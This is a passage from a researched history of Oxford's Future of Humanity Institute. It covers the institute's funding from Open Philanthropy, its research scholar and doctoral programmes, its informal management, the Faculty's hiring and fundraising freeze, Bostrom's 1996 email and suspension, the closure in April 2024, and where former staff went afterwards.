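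The 2018 award covered AI risk in general, but the technical AI safety researchers were not among its largest items. Many people who built AI systems doubted that safety was a real science, and FHI's researchers responded by regularly attending and publishing at AI conferences. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Owain Evans and two research scholars helped create a test that major developers still use to check whether AI systems answer truthfully. This work partly answers Open Philanthropy's doubt about FHI's technical skill, at least in machine learning.

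### Scholars and doctoral students

The two scholars who worked with Evans came through the Research Scholars Programme. Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, led the programme from its start in 2018. FHI's job advertisements drew plenty of applicants, but its staff often found them too attached to narrow topics and uninterested in connecting their research with other people's. The programme gave promising young researchers two years at FHI to learn and contribute.

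In 2018 FHI also started scholarships for doctoral (DPhil) students at Oxford. The students came from nearly every academic division, and their subjects included law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. FHI would have found it hard to achieve this breadth by hiring because, according to Sandberg, it was nearly impossible to arrange senior posts for people whose discipline belonged to another faculty.

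Three of Open Philanthropy's later grants, worth $5.6m or 28% of the total, were for the scholars, the doctoral students and other early-career researchers. The scholars' programme was also one of the largest items in the 2018 award. Training may therefore have been the largest single purpose of Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI.

Open Philanthropy decided these grants differently from the earlier ones. Its Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount by combining its members' judgements, according to the write-up *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*. The committee saw the pros and cons much as Open Philanthropy had in earlier write-ups and added no new assessment. It used the same method for the *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* grant and for the $3.1m grant in 2021, which Open Philanthropy paid through the university after the Faculty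 had frozen FHI's hiring.

### Contracts and management

At the end of 2016, FHI had about 24 people, including associates. Shortly before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and academic visitors. Desks filled every possible space, and people had to stand at research meetings. At the 2014 cost of £77,000 for a researcher, 40 people would have cost about £3.1m a year. Costs had risen since then, but the 2018 award could have paid for most or all of them if FHI had drawn the full amount. Lack of space and of permission to hire now limited FHI more than lack of money did.

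Most new hires had two- or three-year contracts. Sandberg explains that dismissing someone from the university was practically impossible, so FHI used short contracts to take a chance on unusual candidates. It offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them. He thinks this favoured people who loved the work over those who wanted a secure career. It must also have deterred some good researchers who could not risk a short contract, though Sandberg does not discuss them.

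Short contracts made FHI dependent on constant recruitment. If all 40 people had been on first contracts and 30% had stayed on, FHI would have needed nine to fourteen new people a year to stay the same size. The true figure was lower, because Bostrom, Sandberg and several others stayed for many years. Even if only half that many people left each year, FHI would lose half its staff within three to five years if hiring stopped.

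FHI had little formal management. It held very few planning meetings, and most meetings were for discussing ideas or presenting research. Bostrom protected his own concentration as carefully as that of his staff. Tanya Singh, who held senior operations jobs at FHI over five years and was at times his assistant, told Ough that she had knocked on his door only seven or eight times.

This suited people who already knew what they wanted to study. One member told Sandberg that FHI succeeded because it had the right people and intellectual culture, and that no management process could reproduce that success. But the arrangement suited a group of four better than one of 40. Sandberg concedes that a growing organisation must gradually replace informal habits with some structure, and that FHI "somewhat failed" to do so gracefully.

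Cotton-Barratt was more direct when he resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he later showed to Ough, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put too little effort into communicating with staff. He still thought Bostrom had done a great job of building FHI. Cotton-Barratt had run one of FHI's largest programmes, so he was well placed to judge, and his criticism resembles the one Open Philanthropy had made in 2017.

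### The Centre for Effective Altruism and Trajan House

FHI's closest partner outside the university was the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity co-founded by William MacAskill. CEA promoted effective altruism, the movement from which FHI drew many of its staff and much of its money.

The two organisations jointly ran the Global Priorities Project, which studied how governments should set priorities and handle unprecedented risks from technology. The project held a workshop with Finland's foreign ministry and published the resulting report, *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, in 2017.

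FHI had hired MacAskill and Hilary Greaves to set up the Global Priorities Institute, which was a different body despite the similar name. FHI and the new institute were both part of Oxford University, but CEA was not.

CEA's Oxford address, like FHI's, was Littlegate House for some years. FHI moved to Trajan House in 2021, during the pandemic, when few of its staff were coming to the office. Until the move, it had long shared premises with the Uehiro Centre. By the time GovAI relaunched, GovAI was in the same building as FHI, CEA and the Global Priorities Institute. CEA was also GovAI's temporary fiscal sponsor, handling its money until the new non-profit could do so itself.

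Open Philanthropy also paid the $400,000 for FHI's administration through a charity, CEA's parent Effective Ventures Foundation UK, rather than through the university. It did not publish a reason, but this kept the money out of the account the Faculty held for FHI, which would have been useful once the Faculty had frozen fundraising and hiring.

The charity also received £1.5m from Open Philanthropy for FHI's offices in Oxford, which FHI shared with several other organisations. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space* dates this grant to December 2022. It is not one of the eight grants in the table because the money went to the charity, and Open Philanthropy did not say how much of the space was for FHI.

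## The hiring freeze and the closure, 2020–2024

In late 2020 Oxford stopped FHI from taking on new staff or research scholars and froze its fundraising. FHI attributed both freezes to the Faculty of Philosophy in its closing statement, while Ough attributes the hiring freeze to the university. The Faculty ran FHI's appointments, so it must have enforced the hiring freeze, whoever ordered it.

The freeze came as a shock to FHI, although staff had considered the possibility. In 2019 they had listed possible threats to the institute's survival in a shared document and voted on them. According to Ough, many suggested some form of administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. Another suggestion was that too much of FHI's research stayed in private documents and had no wider effect. The list itself also seems to have stayed private and had no wider effect.

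### How the freeze shrank the staff

Because FHI relied on short contracts, the hiring freeze could shrink it without any dismissals. A three-year contract signed just before the freeze would end in late 2023, and most others would end sooner. Places on the Research Scholars Programme lasted two years, so without new entrants it would be empty by late 2022. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, a personal post about the closure, Sandberg (2024) wrote that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

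Oxford occasionally relaxed the ban after negotiation. Some people could evidently stay on, since Sandberg, Toby Ord and the engineer Eric Drexler all remained until the institute closed.

By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen from a peak of about 40 to its 2017 level, probably a loss of a third or more. The fall was due partly to expired contracts and partly to GovAI's departure in 2021.

The administrative work did not shrink to match. Tanya Singh, on the operations staff, sometimes worked 22-hour days. When she left that June, the Faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. FHI's seminars became rarer. Sandberg mentions, without explaining why, that FHI also lost the ability to update its website in 2022. The public description of its aims therefore stayed as it had been in 2020. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told Ough that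 FHI seemed to be "dying a slow death".

### Why much of the 2018 award went unspent

The freeze was only one reason FHI left so much of Open Philanthropy's 2018 award unspent. Open Philanthropy meant the award to last three years from July 2018, so FHI had more than two years to spend it before the freeze. The Faculty's shortage of administrators to handle hiring probably mattered more than Sandberg's brief remark about it suggests.

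The award was also very large for an institute of FHI's size. At the 2014 cost of £77,000 a year for each researcher, FHI would have needed about 58 people to spend the maximum of £13.4m in three years. The number would be somewhat lower at 2018 costs, but FHI never had more than about 40 staff, and other funders were paying for some of them. FHI would have had to grow much faster than it did, and the Faculty was slow to appoint anyone. A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that this slowness had once lost FHI a recruit. Sandberg adds that the rules made it impossible to hire people without a conventional academic background, and that this in practice kept FHI from hiring some people from under-represented groups.

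Some of the "unspent" money may never have reached Oxford, because about £4m of the award was conditional on hiring. Sandberg does not say how much was left over, so he may mean this conditional money, money already in FHI's account, or both.

### What the fundraising freeze covered

The fundraising freeze must have allowed some new money, because Open Philanthropy made grants from 2021 onwards for early-career researchers ($3.1m), for a survey of economists and for administration.

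Neither Sandberg nor the closing statement defines the freeze. FHI may have negotiated exceptions, as it did for hiring, or arranged the $3.1m before the freeze began. Alternatively, the Faculty may have objected mainly to money that would create new university posts, which would fit all three grants. FHI could spend the early-career money on scholars already in Oxford and on doctoral students, who are not employees. The survey was too small to need a new appointment, and the administration grant, which might well have paid for new staff, bypassed the university. This is an inference from three grants, and the actual terms may have been different.

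Oxford could also turn down funding without a formal freeze. During the first wave of COVID-19, Jan Kulveit and other FHI researchers ran a forecasting project that gave several governments tailored analysis and reached 10,000 users a day. Kulveit wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which might have warned of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but some of the money would have gone to outside software engineers. The university found it too difficult to accept, so the expansion never happened. Kulveit told Ough that the timescale of academic grants did not match that of the crisis.

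### FHI's case against the Faculty

Most of FHI's former staff blame the Faculty's administration for the closure. Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and jokingly defines a unit, "the Oxford", as the work of reading and writing 308 emails. It took that many to get one small grant paid into FHI's account at the Faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. The figure comes from a single grant, which FHI's staff presumably chose because it was extreme, and it doesn't show who caused the delay.

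Bostrom stressed the difference in culture. In a statement to the *Guardian* that the Oxford Times quoted, he wrote of "a pressure to conform" and then "a death by bureaucracy", and noted that most of FHI's researchers were by then not philosophers. FHI wanted to hire fast and change direction often, but the Faculty, he told Ough, was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them 40 years later with someone who would teach the same thing.

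Several former staff dated the decline in relations to 2018, when Chris Timpson became the Faculty's chair. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020 because of the new rules and procedures. If his dates are right, the trouble began well before the freeze. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freezes and related measures were meant to throttle FHI's work. They were well placed to describe the effects, but none is known to have taken part in the decision, so their accounts are weaker evidence of the motive.

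### The case against FHI

The Faculty has given no account of its own. Timpson declined to comment, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with the same short statement it had given the press. Most of what can be said on the Faculty's behalf therefore comes from people who worked at FHI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator, wrote on an effective altruism forum that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences Ough collected were small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the Faculty to pay the monthly charges. None of this would justify closing an institute, but it helps explain why administrators with many other duties might have tired of FHI.

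Sandberg accepts part of the blame. He writes that FHI did not put enough effort into university politics to form a stable relationship with the Faculty, and that it several times made "serious missteps" in its messages to other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how they would come across. He also thinks it handled its growth poorly. In his personal post, he compares Oxford to a coral reef full of nooks where odd fish can thrive, and FHI to a fish that had outgrown its hole. An organisation in that position, he writes, must either enlarge the hole and upset its neighbours or leave itself open to predators.

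Two attempts to improve matters made them worse. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor, the head of the university, to give the institute more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received. Then the Faculty received Owen Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter of August 2021, though not from him. In it he had written that Bostrom put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that the institute had suffered as a result. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant but said that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

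Niel Bowerman, FHI's former assistant director, told Ough that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same Faculty and had similar interests, outlasted FHI. Ough calls it "less zany" and easier for other academics to understand. Its survival counts against the idea that the Faculty's bureaucracy would have destroyed any institute of this kind, although the comparison is loose because FHI was older and had grown in a less orderly way.

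Bostrom reports that Oxford's stated reason for the closure was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. The university has not contradicted him. Sandberg also complains of the Faculty's limited capacity, so the two sides nearly agree about the shortage, but they differ over its cause. FHI's members blame needless procedures, while their critics blame the institute for creating extra work and neglecting the people who had to do it. Both explanations are probably true. The freeze must also have made the shortage worse, because FHI could not freely hire administrators to replace those who left.

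### Plans to rescue it

FHI's senior staff discussed leaving Bostrom in charge of research and having a chief executive manage the institute, which would have answered Cotton-Barratt's main criticism. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, and held talks with the Faculty of Physics about moving there. Staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to Physics, but Ough offers no evidence beyond their suspicion.

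They also considered leaving the university, as GovAI had done, but many were reluctant because they valued their connection with Oxford. That reluctance hurt FHI, because leaving was a realistic option. FHI had a willing funder, and GovAI, in the same building, had shown that it could be done. An independent FHI would have lost some prestige, but it could have hired whoever it wanted.

### The email of 1996

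On 9 January 2023 Sandberg posted on Twitter Bostrom's apology for an email he had sent in 1996, aged 23, to a mailing list for transhumanists, who favour using technology to enhance human beings. In a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, Bostrom had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and that he liked the bluntness of the sentence. He had then used a racial slur to show how he thought others would hear the sentence. Bostrom published the email himself after learning that Émile Torres had found it and was likely to release it. Torres was a critic who had previously supported longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority.

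Bostrom wrote that he completely repudiated the "disgusting email" and said he had apologised for it within a day of sending it. He called unequal access to education, nutrition and health care deeply unfair, but wrote that he lacked the expertise to say whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups. Torres and others took the email and the apology together as evidence that longtermism was a form of eugenics. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology too.

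The university suspended Bostrom during an investigation and barred him from contacting his colleagues or working for FHI. According to Ough, Oxford then refused to discuss the institute's future with the remaining staff, saying this was a matter for the director. In August 2023 a representative of the university told Bostrom, "We do not consider you to be a racist", and accepted that his apology was sincere. He returned to work. Within a few months the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

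The email cannot have caused FHI's decline, because when it surfaced the hiring freeze was already more than two years old, GovAI and Cotton-Barratt had left, and the headcount had fallen. It could still have influenced the final decision. Bostrom says that he asked the university and was told the email had played no part, but Oxford had cleared him, so it could hardly have given the email as a reason anyway. The suspension certainly did some damage, because it left FHI without its director for about seven months while its survival was in doubt.

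FHI also had a link with Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who supported effective altruism. In the summer of 2022, FHI staff and many others from their building travelled to the Bahamas, where he was planning to give large sums to longtermist causes. His business collapsed later that year, exposing a huge fraud and embarrassing those associated with him. This too came long after the freeze began, though it cannot have helped FHI's relations with the Faculty.

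Most of the press criticism came later still. The student newspaper *Cherwell* ran *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, which took the quoted phrase from Torres and listed the scandals around effective altruism. The *Guardian* put Elon Musk's backing of Bostrom in its headline. *End of the Future of Humanity*, in a US advocacy group's *Biopolitical Times*, called effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism "pernicious ideologies". These articles show how FHI's opponents saw it, but they appeared after Oxford had made its decision.

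### The closure and the final report

In March 2024 a university IT worker told Hammond at his desk that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. Bostrom was in the Alps working on a book. He later told Ough that the news was a relief because he had expected the Faculty to "let us bleed out". FHI closed on 16 April.

The university issued two short statements. It told the Oxford Times that it regularly considered "the best structures" for its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It told Cherwell that the decision had been difficult, and thanked the research team for an important contribution. It gave no specific reason in either statement.

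Sandberg's final report came out four days before the closure. It is the fullest record of what FHI's members thought they had achieved, and it is franker about their failures than institutional histories usually are. His chapter on the last years covers the freeze and the emails to the Faculty but leaves out Cotton-Barratt's resignation, Bankman-Fried, the 1996 email and Bostrom's suspension. Anyone who read only that chapter would conclude that bureaucracy alone caused the closure.

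Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than "big funding". Much of FHI's largest award went unspent, which supports his view. He advises anyone founding a similar institute to shield its researchers from bureaucracy without ignoring institutional politics. In his personal post, he adds that FHI's members shared a picture of the world that may have needed more constant challenge. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, is much harsher. She told Ough that a good part of FHI's research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to the understanding of global risk, and that Bostrom's autocratic leadership had overridden signs of trouble.

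At a farewell gathering in an Oxford pub, Ord called FHI's closure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. That seems right about the last year, but the hiring freeze and the bad relations that led to it are enough to explain the earlier decline.

### Where the staff and programmes went

Most of the senior researchers stayed in the same field. By 2025 Stuart Armstrong was chief mathematician of a start-up he had co-founded to develop safe AI, and Drexler was still working on AI governance and strategy. Sandberg kept his home in Oxford but moved much of his work to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, where he hoped that the new Mimir Centre for Long Term Futures would become something like FHI for northern Europe. Bostrom left academia and told Ough that he had had enough of it.

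In his book, Ough places Ord at Forethought, an Oxford non-profit outside the university that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and also employs William MacAskill and the former FHI researcher Fin Moorhouse. In his later magazine article, Ough says Ord works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which had given FHI its first money. Ord may have moved or held both positions.

GovAI survived as an independent organisation because it had left FHI before the closure. FHI's other programmes had no single successor. Dozens of former members continued working on their subjects at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies, and researchers elsewhere took up the question of whether AI systems might be sentient. Some admirers proposed an "FHI of the West" in Berkeley, California.

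Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes that the university designed it to replace FHI. The lab's description resembles FHI's and the timing is suggestive, but the lab had entirely new staff and paid far more attention to classical philosophy.
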